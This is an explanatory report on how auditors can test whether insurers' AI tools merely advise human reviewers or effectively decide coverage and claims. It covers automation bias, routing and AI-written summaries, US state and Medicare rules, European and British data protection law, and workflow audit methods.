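# Auditing whether an insurer's AI advises or decides

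## Supporting a decision and making it

Insurers use artificial intelligence (AI) when they decide whom to cover, what to charge, which treatments to approve, and which claims to pay or investigate for fraud. They commonly say that the AI only supports decisions and that people make them. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, spoke to a working group of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), through which US state regulators coordinate their work. According to the minutes (NAIC, 2026), the most consistent answer Imsirovic gets to questions about governance is that a human is in the loop. Imsirovic hears this mostly in conversation and had not seen much documentation.

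An auditor can test that answer. The test matters because a physician's or adjuster's signature protects a policyholder only if the person signing would sometimes reject the software's proposal.

The systems are common. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compiles four NAIC surveys of mostly large US insurers. The share using AI, planning to use it or exploring it was 88% of car insurers in 2021, 70% of home insurers and 58% of life insurers in 2023, and 84% of health insurers in the latest survey. Claims handling was the most common use among car insurers (80%), while 75% of life insurers named underwriting. These figures include plans as well as working systems. For actual use in health insurance, *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) reports that 37% of large insurers use AI for prior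 authorization and 44% for deciding claims. It adds that concrete evidence on how well the tools work is scarce.

### Who signs, and what changes the result

Underwriting is the decision whether to accept an applicant and in which risk class. An underwriter formally makes this decision, but for ordinary car and home policies an insurer may apply its rules automatically and issue the policy before anyone has looked at the application. Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Nurses or other staff can often approve a request, while a denial usually goes to a physician such as the insurer's medical director. A claims adjuster decides whether to pay a claim and how much. An adjuster or a specialist investigator decides whether to investigate suspected fraud. An investigation does not itself refuse the claim, but it usually delays payment.

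Pricing doesn't fit the pattern well. Actuaries design a rating plan, the insurer commonly files it with the state, and a formula then sets each customer's premium. Nobody signs off on an individual premium unless an underwriter has discretion to adjust it. So when an insurer says that people make its pricing decisions, that may be true only of the rating plan.

Here, the reviewer is whoever formally makes or approves the decision. A recommendation is any AI output that points towards a decision, including a risk score, a fraud flag or a predicted length of stay in a nursing home. Formal authority belongs to the reviewer, and legislators sometimes insist on this. InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers* reports that a model act from the National Council of Insurance Legislators would require a qualified human professional to make any decision to deny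 a claim. Something has actual influence on a decision if changing it would change the result, whether or not it has formal authority.

The industry's vocabulary blurs the difference between supporting a decision and making it. The NAIC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Evaluation Supplement*, a set of questions for examiners, sorts systems into three kinds. Automation involves no human intervention. Augmentation suggests an answer to the human making the decision, or advises them. Support provides information without suggesting an answer. An insurer whose software recommends denials to a physician may say that it "supports" the physician, but the NAIC's definitions would class the software as augmentation. Augmentation covers both a physician who weighs each suggestion and one who approves them all without weighing them.

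Two more terms distinguish those physicians. Use of an AI is *advisory* when its output is only one input to the decision and the reviewer would depart from it if the facts of the case warranted that. Use is *determinative* when the output settles the decision in practice, whoever formally signs it.

### When an output influences a case

Both definitions depend on what a reviewer would have done in circumstances that may never have arisen. Let x be the facts of a case, a the recommendation the reviewer sees ("deny", "pay" or none), and D(x,a) the decision the reviewer then makes. The output influences the case if D would differ under another recommendation or under none.

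McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) use the same idea in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* and call it potential decisions. They take it from causal inference, the branch of statistics that compares, for example, what happened to a patient on a drug with what would have happened without it. The human in their model always makes the final decision and may know things that the algorithm does not. A human can therefore make the final decision while the algorithm has any amount of influence on it, from none to complete.

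In an invented example, a homeowner claims $4,000 after water damages a kitchen. The policy covers a sudden burst and excludes a slow leak. The insurer's software works from photographs, finds old staining and recommends denial. Two adjusters, Hale and Brandt, handle such claims. Hale reads the whole file, including the plumber's report, whatever the software recommends. Brandt reads the file only when there is no recommendation and otherwise follows the software.

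| What the plumber's report shows | Adjuster | Decision if the software recommends denial | Decision with no recommendation | Decision if the software recommends payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow leak (excluded) | Hale | Deny | Deny | Deny |
| Slow leak (excluded) | Brandt | Deny | Deny | Pay |
| Sudden burst (covered) | Hale | Pay | Pay | Pay |
| Sudden burst (covered) | Brandt | Deny | Pay | Pay |

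Suppose the leak was slow. The software recommends denial, Hale denies the claim, and Brandt would have denied it too. Both decisions would be correct, and both files would show the same recommendation, the same outcome and a human signature. Agreement in this case doesn't show whether the software influenced the adjuster, because a reviewer may agree with an AI simply because the AI is right. Hale and Brandt would decide differently only if the pipe burst suddenly and the stains came from an older, unrelated leak. If the software is right on 95 claims in every 100 and Hale never errs, Hale agrees with it 95% of the time and Brandt 100%, so the agreement rates for an advisory use and a fully determinative one differ by only five percentage points.

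With two decisions and three possible messages, there are eight possible patterns of response. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation can only move a person towards the recommended action, which leaves the four patterns in the table. This assumption is reasonable but can fail. For example, an adjuster who distrusts the software might look harder for reasons to pay when it recommends denial.

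Real reviewers usually fall somewhere between Hale and Brandt, so determinative use is a matter of degree. The degree depends on how often reviewers follow the software's output when the facts support a different decision. This rate can differ between recommendations to pay and recommendations to deny. Suppose reviewers correct 90 of every 100 mistaken recommendations to pay but only 10 of every 100 mistaken recommendations to deny. The insurer could truthfully report that its staff overrule the software, but when the software wrongly recommended denying a claim, it would still determine the outcome about nine times in ten.

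The phrase "close to it" is needed because a reviewer who follows a wrong recommendation might have made the same mistake unaided. The definition includes the case with no recommendation for the same reason. The methodological paper *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows that a suitable experiment can reveal the difference in error rates between people working alone and people working with AI, even when neither error rate can be known by itself. An auditor may therefore be able to establish that an AI makes decisions worse without knowing how often those decisions are wrong.

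All this assumes someone can determine what the facts call for. That is feasible for an exclusion for slow leaks. But two careful physicians may disagree about a borderline judgment of medical necessity, and a reviewer's failure to depart from the AI is then much weaker evidence that the AI is making the decision.

Brandt's habit is called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking. It need not involve laziness or bad faith. When a tool is usually right, its users learn that checking rarely finds an error, and agreeing takes less work than building a case for disagreement. Mello and colleagues note that insurance staff who work on claims often lack clinical expertise, work under extreme time pressure and may struggle to spot errors in AI outputs. InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC regulators debate the scope of AI guardrails* reports that consumer advocates warned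 the NAIC that overreliance on automation could leave gaps in accountability. People also sometimes ignore good advice, so experiments have to measure the bias in each setting. Automation bias differs from obedience. Mello and colleagues report a concern that insurers press reviewers to follow AI recommendations closely to cut costs. A reviewer who sees an error but signs anyway, for fear of a manager, produces the same D(x,a) as one who never noticed it. Better training might help reviewers notice errors, but it would not stop them from signing out of fear.

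### Four places where an AI can shape a result

The recommendation is the most visible way an AI can influence a decision, and the one that D(x,a) describes directly. An AI can also influence the decision by routing cases, timing the review and selecting the evidence the reviewer sees. In each case, the software can determine much of the outcome beforehand, even if the reviewer's judgment is entirely independent.

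Routing is the sorting of cases into those the system approves automatically and those it sends to a person. Mello and colleagues see promise in it because insurers approve most prior authorization requests anyway, so automating the clear approvals would cut delays and free medical staff for harder files. But a physician who receives only the requests the software would not approve knows before opening each one that the software did not approve it. The NAIC's list of AI uses in claims includes assignment of claims, triage and fast-tracking, so the same issue arises outside health insurance. In one lawsuit that Cole and colleagues describe, Black homeowners blame State Farm's algorithmic tools for racial disparities in how the company processed claims. They point to a White neighbor with similar roof damage whose claim went through a significantly different process. Because the allegation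 concerns how claims were processed, proof that an adjuster signed every decision would not answer it.

Timing matters most in concurrent review, where an insurer reassesses the need for care while the patient is still receiving it. Suppose software predicts a 14-day nursing home stay, and the insurer schedules its review for day 14. Even if the reviewing physician ignores the prediction, the patient could lose coverage on day 14, when without the prediction the question might not have come up until day 20. A fraud flag on a car claim can similarly delay the driver's payment by weeks, even if the investigator clears the claim.

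The selection of evidence may be the hardest of the four to detect. Imsirovic told the NAIC that insurers use AI to summarize claims for adjusters and, in underwriting, to turn unstructured documents into structured data. Mello and colleagues warn that when AI tools assemble the evidence and write the summary, they may give medical reviewers preconceived notions of the "right" answer. In the notation above, the reviewer sees only the part of x that the software has chosen. If the summary of the kitchen claim had left out the plumber's report, even Hale would have denied the claim, although the policy covers burst pipes. An auditor who changed the recommendation but not the summary would see no change in Hale's decisions and would wrongly conclude that the AI had no influence on them.

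Mello and colleagues propose a strict remedy. Insurers would have to attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that a medical professional assesses more complex requests without seeing an AI-curated summary or the tool's recommendation to deny. They accept that this would save less time. It would also remove much of the reason insurers buy the tools, so insurers can be expected to resist it.

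### The argument over scope at the NAIC

Insurers and regulators have already disagreed over whether to examine systems that influence a decision without making the final one. In late 2025, the NAIC working group was drafting the questions that later became its supplement. The American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI), the industry's leading trade association, sent the group a letter on December 2, *AI Systems Evaluation Tool 2.0* (2025). It asked the group to exclude algorithms that do not make autonomous decisions, saying they "are not AI applications".

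The working group took up the request five days later. According to the NAIC (2026) minutes, Amanda Theisen of Iowa replied that such systems should stay in scope because they influence decisions, even if they might not make them. Mary Block of Vermont agreed that the scope should not be limited to autonomous decisions. Dan Bumpus of Virginia pointed out that the NAIC's model bulletin already defines an AI system as having varying levels of autonomy. The group made no change.

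ACLI's definitional argument was weak, since a system that recommends a denial is still AI when a person signs the denial. Its practical objection was better. The same letter warned that counting indirect effects would pull in the AI embedded in common products and make reporting unwieldy. If any influence is enough, it is hard to see where an inventory would end. The regulators partly addressed this objection at the same meeting, where they agreed that models have "direct consumer impact" if they augment or automate decisions about consumers, and left out models that support those decisions. Read literally, this means that software that summarizes a claim file without suggesting an answer belongs in an insurer's total count of AI systems but not in the count of models that directly affect consumers. That exclusion is awkward because such software can determine which evidence an adjuster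 reads.

A November 2026 draft conceded more to the industry by letting regulators leave out rule-based systems and fixed formulas altogether, according to The Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026). The industry had won that exemption by arguing that such models are static and transparent, a different argument from the one ACLI had made a year earlier. When a system that remains in scope has a human reviewer, the draft still has examiners consider whether that person has real authority to reverse a decision and whether overrides actually happen.

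## What the law requires a human to do

The NAIC's draft has examiners look for a human reviewer's authority to reverse a decision, but legislatures also demand other things of the reviewer. Some places require only that the reviewer rely on something besides the software. Others require a licensed clinician to consider the patient's own circumstances, or require the person's involvement to be meaningful. A workflow that is lawful in one state can therefore be unlawful in another.

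Most US statutes on the subject cover only utilization review, in which a health insurer judges whether care is medically necessary. They do not necessarily cover refusals on other grounds, such as the policy excluding the treatment, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organization.

### A denial based solely on AI

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 77* (2025) sets the lowest threshold. An AI-based algorithm may not be the "sole basis" of a decision to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Illinois has a similar rule.

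A signature doesn't show that an insurer has complied. Suppose Brandt, the adjuster who follows the software without reading the file, were a physician reviewing treatment requests in Nebraska. Brandt's denials would break the state's sole-basis rule, because the software's output would be the only basis for each one. But in most real cases, the insurer could easily defend itself by pointing to a page of the patient's chart or a coverage guideline, which is arguably a second basis even if it would never have changed the result. The rule therefore doesn't cover a physician who reads everything but always defers to the software. An AI's use can be determinative, as this report uses the term, and still be lawful under a sole-basis rule.

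Other provisions of Nebraska's law narrow this gap. A physician must make every adverse determination on prior authorization, though a clinical peer may do so if the provider requesting the care isn't a physician. The reviewer must have the training, knowledge or expertise to apply the guidelines to the service in question. The company doing the review may not reward or penalize its reviewers based on how many denials they issue or uphold. An auditor can check a license or a bonus plan much more easily than a physician's reasons.

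The sole-basis rule doesn't cover approvals, so software may approve a request without human review. This fits how insurers say they use AI. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) cites an NAIC survey in which 68% of companies selling individual major medical insurance were using or exploring AI to approve prior authorization requests, and 12% to deny them. But the law doesn't treat routing as a decision, even when software chooses which requests a physician will see. The word "delay" in the law offers some protection. If software moves a request into a slower queue on its own, on grounds of medical necessity, a patient could argue that the algorithm alone delayed the care.

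### Texas and the word "partly"

Texas went further, but how far is unclear. As introduced, *S.B. No. 815* was a sole-basis rule much like Nebraska's. In March 2025, a Senate committee replaced it with a far stricter substitute that would have barred insurers from using an automated system in any way to suggest, recommend or assist in making a denial. The law that passed falls between the two. It bars a utilization review agent, meaning whoever conducts the review for the insurer, from using an automated decision system "to make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination."

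On a broad reading, the word "partly" must have its own effect. If software recommends a denial and the physician gives the recommendation some weight, the software has arguably made part of the determination. The law's definition of an automated decision system also includes systems that suggest or recommend.

The argument for a narrow reading is that the committee's version listed suggesting, recommending and assisting separately from making, and the legislature removed all but making from the final ban. On this reading, a physician could consult a system's recommendation as long as the physician made the determination. The definition would only determine which systems the ban applies to, and not everything those systems do would be banned.

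The drafting history favors the narrow reading, but the wording does not rule out the broad one. Official summaries don't help much. When the Texas Department of Insurance proposed rules to implement the law, it described the law as a ban on using such a system to make an adverse determination and left out "wholly or partly." The Kansas briefing says Texas insurers may use AI only for administrative support or fraud detection, but that overstates the law, which does not stop AI from approving care. An auditor should report findings under both readings.

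The law exempts administrative support but doesn't define the term. An insurer might therefore claim the exemption for a tool that summarizes medical records, however much the summaries influence decisions.

The ban applies to health plans issued or renewed from January 1, 2026. The Texas Department of Insurance also proposed adding it to the rules for medical reviews under workers' compensation, one of the few places where these laws extend beyond ordinary health insurance. For health plans, the department proposed requiring each denial notice to identify the physician or other provider who made the determination. It adopted its amendments to these rules in November 2026, effective November 29, according to its *Proposed and Adopted Rules for 2026* (2026).

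### The clinician and the individual patient

Other laws specify what the human must consider. The California Legislature's *SB 1120* (2024) bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may determine medical necessity. That person must review and consider the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's medical history where applicable, and the patient's individual circumstances. The insurer must also ensure that the tool does not base its determination solely on a group dataset, which shows how other patients fared.

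The better reading of California's law is that approvals don't need a clinician, though this isn't obvious from the text. The clause on who may determine medical necessity isn't limited to denials, and read alone it would require a clinician for each approval. But it refers back to a subdivision that reserves only denials and modifications for clinicians, and another subdivision implies that the plan's own personnel can approve requests.

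The Maryland General Assembly's *House Bill 820* (2025) follows California closely. The text that passed the House bars an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying health care services and from replacing the health care provider's role in the determination. It also requires the tool to base "its determinations" on clinical information about the patient, which makes sense only if the tool may determine some things, presumably approvals. The law took effect on October 1, 2025.

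Secondary accounts often describe these two statutes as sole-basis rules. The Kansas briefing does so for California, and the legal news site Mondaq (2026) for Maryland. Both statutes use the word "solely", but only in the clause about group data, so an audit program based on these accounts would test for the wrong thing.

Medicare Advantage, the form of Medicare that private insurers run, has its own federal rules. Under the regulation as FindLaw reproduces it, an insurer that expects to deny care as medically unnecessary must have the case reviewed before it issues the decision, by a physician or other appropriate professional with expertise appropriate to the service. The insurer must base every determination of medical necessity on the individual's circumstances, even when it doesn't expect to deny care and no such review is required.

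The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, applied these rules to algorithms in a February 2024 memo, *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*. Under the memo, insurers may use software to help make coverage decisions, including to predict how long a patient will need nursing home care. But "that prediction alone" cannot be the basis for ending coverage. Someone must reassess the patient before the insurer issues a notice ending coverage, and the patient must no longer need that level of care. An algorithm alone also cannot justify refusing a hospital admission.

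The reassessment rule is unusually easy to audit, because a notice dated before any reassessment shows a breach. But the rule doesn't stop an insurer from letting the software's prediction set the date of the reassessment. CMS later proposed further guardrails for AI but left them out of its final rule for 2026, according to the AAMC's *CMS Releases CY26 MA Part D Policy and Technical Changes Final Rule*.

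These laws leave unclear whether a clinician who reads only an AI-written summary has complied. California requires review of the patient's history without specifying the original record, so an insurer could argue that a good summary is enough. Arizona's law, which Mondaq quotes, requires medical directors to "exercise independent medical judgment" and forbids them to rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That wording is more relevant to AI-written summaries but doesn't mention them.

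The strictest wording is in the *Insurance Artificial Intelligence Model Draft* (2025) from the National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), which would require a professional to analyze the facts of the claim and the terms of the policy "independently of any system or algorithm" and to check the accuracy of the system's output. An adjuster working only from an AI summary would not meet that standard. The draft isn't limited to medical necessity, so its wording would suit property claims as well as health claims, but a model act has no legal force until a state enacts it.

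### Meaningful involvement in Europe, Britain and California

European data protection law applies to all insurers, so it governs decisions that the US health statutes leave out, such as refusing life cover or a car insurance claim. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply where the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorizes it, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the insurer must still let the customer obtain human intervention and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

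The word "meaningful" comes from guidelines by European data protection authorities, not from Article 22 itself. Under those guidelines, the article still applies to a decision if the human involvement is only a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in case C-634/21 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter, carry out or end a contract. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied a score on a loan applicant, and the lender refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that its clients made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice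 also reasoned that treating the lender as the only decision maker would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually could not explain a score that somebody else had calculated.

SCHUFA made the same defense that insurers make for AI that "supports" decisions, but the court considered how much the score actually influenced the decision. The ruling applies most directly when an insurer buys a risk or fraud score from a vendor and its staff rely heavily on it, and less directly when the insurer produces the score itself. The court did not set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

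Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone judging that must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. The Act permits many solely automated decisions, subject to safeguards such as human intervention on request, but it permits those that use health data only on narrow grounds, including explicit consent. A car insurer can therefore automate more freely than a life insurer that asks about illnesses. Neither the British law nor the GDPR exempts a decision just because it is an approval.

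California's privacy regulations on automated decisions contain the most practical definition of human involvement. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. These rules mostly don't apply to insurers, because the final list of significant decisions omits insurance, which earlier drafts included, and the privacy law covers insurers only for personal information that the state's Insurance Code does not govern. An auditor can use the definition as a benchmark but generally can't treat a claim denial that fails to meet it as a violation.

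### The thresholds side by side

| Threshold | Law | Decisions covered | Are approvals exempt? | Fact that would show a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is not the sole basis | Nebraska LB 77 | Denying, delaying or modifying care for medical necessity | Yes | The reviewer relied on nothing except the AI's output |
| AI does not make the denial | Texas SB 815 | Adverse determinations in utilization review | Yes | The software denied care without a human decision; on the broad reading, its recommendation contributed to a denial |
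| A clinician considers the individual | California SB 1120 | Denying, delaying or modifying care for medical necessity | Probably | An unqualified person decided, or the clinician did not consider the patient's history and circumstances |
| A clinician considers the individual | Maryland HB 820 | Denying, delaying or modifying health care services | Yes, by implication | The tool took the provider's place, or used only group data |
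| A clinician considers the individual | Medicare Advantage rules and CMS guidance | Medical necessity decisions, including ending care under way | From clinician review only | The insurer ended care without reassessing the patient first |
| Human involvement is meaningful | GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, in any line of insurance | No | Human review was a token gesture, and no exception applied or the safeguards were missing |
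| Human involvement is meaningful | UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, in any line of insurance | No | There was no meaningful review, and the insurer lacked the safeguards or, for health data, a permitted ground |
| Human involvement is meaningful | California privacy regulations | Listed significant decisions; insurance is not on the list | No general exemption | Usually none for an insurance decision |

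### A physician who agrees 99% of the time

Suppose a physician at a health insurer signs every denial and follows the AI in 99% of cases. We can test these facts against each of these laws, although no single decision would fall under all of them.

If the physician has the right license and expertise, the insurer has met the requirements about who decides, including Nebraska's rule that a physician make the denial and the equivalent part of California's law. It has also met Medicare's review requirement if the physician acted before the insurer issued the decision.

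Only the broad reading of the Texas law suggests a breach, which would be giving the AI's recommendation weight in a denial. The 99% agreement rate matters little here, because a physician who agreed with the AI 60% of the time could also give its recommendation weight in a denial.

The acceptance rate cannot show whether the AI was the sole basis for a decision, whether the physician considered each patient's circumstances or whether the review was meaningful. Hale, the adjuster who reads every file and never errs, would agree 99% of the time with software that was right 99% of the time. The rate is somewhat stronger evidence in Europe, because the SCHUFA ruling drew on a finding that lenders almost always refused applicants with poor scores. But the ruling's phrase "draws strongly" refers to reliance, which an acceptance rate doesn't measure.

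Suppose the records also show that in 400 of 1,000 denials the physician saw the recommendation and opened nothing else. The AI was then the sole basis for those 400 denials, which breaches Nebraska's law. The physician cannot have considered the patient's history, which California requires, or made the individual decision that the Medicare rules require. On either reading of Texas law, there is a strong case that the software made the determination. The review would hardly count as meaningful in Europe or Britain.

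### Who may inspect the system

Texas lets its insurance commissioner audit and inspect a review agent's use of an automated decision system at any time. Nebraska's insurance department has a similar power over automated utilization management systems and may hire an outside firm to exercise it. California requires insurers to keep their tools open to state inspection, and its health plan regulator must also review compliance during periodic onsite surveys. Maryland requires that the tool be open to inspection by its insurance commissioner.

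Examining only the software can show what it recommends, but not whether physicians read the files. Texas's inspection power covers the agent's *use* of the system, which is the more helpful wording. A Maryland bill would have gone further, according to the Maryland Department of Legislative Services' *Fiscal and Policy Note* (2026). It would have required audits to include an evaluation of a patient's records by a licensed professional who was free to question or override the tool's determination.

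Maryland insurers must also report every quarter whether they used AI or another software tool in making adverse decisions. ResourcePro's *Maryland Updates Insurance Carrier Reporting* gives January 30, 2026 as the due date for the first report on the new form. The answer would show where AI was used, but not whether it advised on the decision or made it.

The main US instrument for life, car and home insurance is the NAIC's model bulletin, which covers every type of state-regulated insurance. KFF counted at least 25 states that had based guidance on it by early April 2026. The bulletin doesn't require a human to make decisions, but it confirms that regulators may ask how an insurer develops and uses its AI and request its testing and audit records. In Europe and Britain, data protection authorities can demand the information they need from any insurer.

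Outsiders have much weaker access. CMS is piloting AI-assisted prior authorization in traditional Medicare in six states and says that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, requested records on how the pilot works and sued in March 2026, alleging that CMS had failed to respond. Mondaq's account of the suit includes an allegation that vendors can collect up to 20% of the savings from denied claims. Nebraska forbids utilization review agents from accepting pay based on how many denials they issue.

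### New state laws and federal pre-emption

In March 2026, Indiana passed a bill that bars insurers from using automated systems to downcode a claim (pay it at a lower rate) on grounds of medical necessity unless a person has reviewed the patient's medical record. A law that covers only outright denials could miss downcoding. KFF's map of laws enacted by April 28, 2026 also includes Alabama, where insurers must ensure that AI-based prior authorization decisions are based on the patient's clinical history and circumstances, and Utah, where insurers must disclose their use of AI. Bills requiring human review or barring AI as the sole decision maker were then pending in Connecticut, Illinois and Maryland.

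The federal government has been trying to override state AI laws in general. Republicans in Congress failed to get a 10-year ban on state AI regulation into the 2025 budget law. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The administration then published a framework asking Congress to pre-empt "cumbersome" state AI laws while sparing general laws that protect consumers and prevent fraud. In May 2026, KFF treated the future of state protections in this area as an open question.

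The framework only makes recommendations, so it does not displace any statute. State insurance laws also have a protection that other AI laws lack. Under the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, a federal statute generally does not override state regulation of insurance unless the statute specifically relates to insurance. Congress could still pass a pre-emption law that specifically relates to insurance.

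An older form of pre-emption, under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), already matters more in practice. ERISA exempts self-funded health plans, in which the employer bears the cost of claims, from most state insurance law, and most workers with employer coverage are in such plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but the Department of Labor has not explained what that means when AI is involved. The department did sue one large claims administrator for allegedly denying claims automatically in bulk without judging medical necessity case by case, and the settlement created a fund for the patients. Medicare Advantage plans are also largely outside state regulation. An auditor therefore needs to know what kind of plan a patient has before choosing a test.

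The EU's AI Act adds duties specific to AI. It classes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk, but not systems for car or home insurance or for claims handling as such. Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can recognize automation bias and override the output. Insurers must assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2, 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest. An auditor should confirm which date applies before treating the duties as binding.

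## Workflow records, system settings and staff targets

An auditor who knows which legal test applies still has to find out what happens to a claim inside the company, and usually starts with a walkthrough. The auditor follows a few real cases from the arrival of the claim or request to the notice the customer receives, comparing the insurer's description of the process with what staff see and do. A dozen cases may be enough to learn how the process works, but they are too few to show how often anything happens.

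### From intake to notice

The auditor should pick the cases from a full list of what the insurer received, including claims that no employee ever opened. An insurer that picks its own examples will probably offer its most careful files. The sample should include cases that the software approved by itself, denials that followed its recommendations and decisions that went against one. If the insurer changed the software during the period, the sample should include cases from before and after the change.

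In each case the auditor marks where AI output enters the workflow, who sees it, and the default, which is what happens if that person does nothing. The table shows these points in an invented workflow for the kitchen claim described earlier, in which software finds old staining in photographs and recommends denial.

| Stage | AI output | Who sees it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Cause of loss, extracted from the homeowner's phone call | Nobody | The system stores "slow leak" |
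| Routing | Complexity score | Team leader | The claim joins the queue for doubtful claims |
| Evidence | One-page summary of the file | Adjuster | The summary opens first, and the plumber's report sits behind another tab |
| Decision | "Deny", with a reason | Adjuster | The form opens with "deny" already selected |
| Notice | Draft letter | Adjuster | The letter goes out overnight |

AI output enters this decision at five points, and the adjuster sees that output at only three. The insurer could still truthfully say that the adjuster signs the decision. The intake entry is the easiest to miss, because "slow leak" looks like something the homeowner reported. The auditor might have to play the recording to learn that the homeowner only said the floor was wet.

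*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, examined how the three largest Medicare Advantage insurers handled requests for post-acute care, such as a nursing home stay after a hospital discharge. It cites an April 2022 document in which naviHealth, a UnitedHealth company that managed such care, instructed employees who took calls from providers not to guide the providers or give them answers to the questions that UnitedHealthcare used to collect information for its decisions. There may have been a good reason, such as preventing coaching. But a provider who misunderstood a question could weaken a patient's case before any clinician saw it, and an auditor who started with the clinician's review would not notice.

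### Trying to depart from the recommendation

A policy may let reviewers overrule the AI even if the software makes that difficult or impossible. The auditor should sit with an adjuster who is logged in to the live system under their own account, and ask them to try entering the opposite of the AI's recommendation. The adjuster can stop just before the final confirmation, or use a dummy claim, so that the test doesn't affect a customer. A demonstration copy is a poor substitute because its permissions may differ, and an administrator's account may have powers that adjusters lack.

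The auditor then counts the steps needed to accept the software's recommendation and the steps needed to reject it. Suppose accepting the denial of the kitchen claim takes one click, while paying it requires a written explanation and a supervisor's approval. The extra steps could be pressure to agree with the software or an ordinary spending control, since paying costs the company $4,000. To find out which, the auditor opens a similar claim on which the software made no recommendation. If paying that claim also requires a supervisor's approval, the insurer is controlling spending. If approval is required only when the software has recommended denial, the insurer has made it harder to disagree with the software.

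A requirement to explain departures from the software's recommendation is harder to judge. Auditors want these explanations recorded, and an insurer needs them to learn from its software's errors. But if agreeing requires no explanation, a tired reviewer has a reason to agree. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove the difference, though reviews would take longer.

According to the minutes in the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026) papers, Imsirovic of AM Best told regulators that an insurer should be able to show an example in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. This is a sensible minimum, but one example proves only that a reviewer could depart from the AI on that occasion, not that other reviewers would. An insurer with thousands of decisions to search will usually find such an example.

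### Policies, contracts and targets

The written policy is the easiest document to obtain. The NAIC's December 2023 model bulletin has no authority of its own, as InsuranceNewsNet notes. *Artificial Intelligence Governance For Insurers* (Das, 2026) explains that the bulletin calls for each insurer to have a written program for using AI responsibly. The program should cover everything from product design to claims, including systems bought from vendors, and provide for staff training and board oversight. An auditor can compare the commitments in the program with other records.

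The auditor also needs the system settings (thresholds, default selections and user permissions) that applied on the date of each sampled decision, along with a history of changes. Today's settings may be better than those in force when the insurer denied the claim. A policy that was accurate when written may also have become outdated. Imsirovic described companies that add a tool to an existing process as a pilot, let more people use it, and only later realize that they never adapted the surrounding process.

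Training material shows what the insurer teaches staff to do when they disagree with the software. It can also reveal pressure unrelated to AI. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that, in a December 2021 presentation, Humana stressed to its reviewers that a long-term acute care hospital was a "high-cost intervention" and urged them to ask "surprise questions" of the providers who recommended one. If denials rise after such a session, the software may not be the cause.

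The payment terms in a vendor's contract show whether the vendor earns more when the insurer pays out less. The contract also determines whether the insurer may test the system and whether the vendor must announce updates. Imsirovic said that insurers can find these rights much harder to obtain than controls they run themselves. Without notice of updates, an insurer may not know that the system its auditor examined in March behaved differently by June.

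Staff targets can undermine a policy that people make the decisions, even if the targets don't mention AI. Suppose a physician must finish 60 requests in an eight-hour day. That allows eight minutes each, so if reading the full record takes 20 minutes, the physician will have to rely on the summary. A target can also refer to the software's output, as in the dispute over nH Predict, an algorithm that naviHealth used to predict how long patients would need care. The auditor should ask for the bonus formula and actual performance reviews, because managers may enforce a target that isn't in any policy.

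Auditors may overlook the business case, the document that persuaded executives to buy or build the tool. In April 2021 CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna, deployed Post-Acute Analytics, a program that used AI to reduce spending on skilled nursing facilities. The Senate staff found that CVS first expected to save about $4 million a year. Within seven months, the company projected that an expanded version would save more than $77 million over three years. A company that forecasts savings of that size expects the tool to change what happens to patients. The forecast gives the auditor a good reason to ask where the savings were supposed to come from, since they could come from earlier discharges or cheaper facilities as well as from denials.

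### Routing

Many insurers say that AI approves the easy cases and people handle the rest. Under this arrangement only people issue denials, but the AI's sorting determines whose cases could be denied.

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests for treatment. Software approves 800 and sends 200 to physicians, who deny 60. The overall denial rate is 6%, which is the 20% chance of reaching a physician multiplied by the 30% chance of being denied there. The software decides the outcome for the 800 it approves. Now suppose two patients have the same condition and the same need, but their hospitals send different records. One sends typed notes, which the software can read, and it approves the request. The other sends a blurred fax, which the software can't read, so the request goes to a physician. Only the second patient risks denial, even if every physician is careful and independent.

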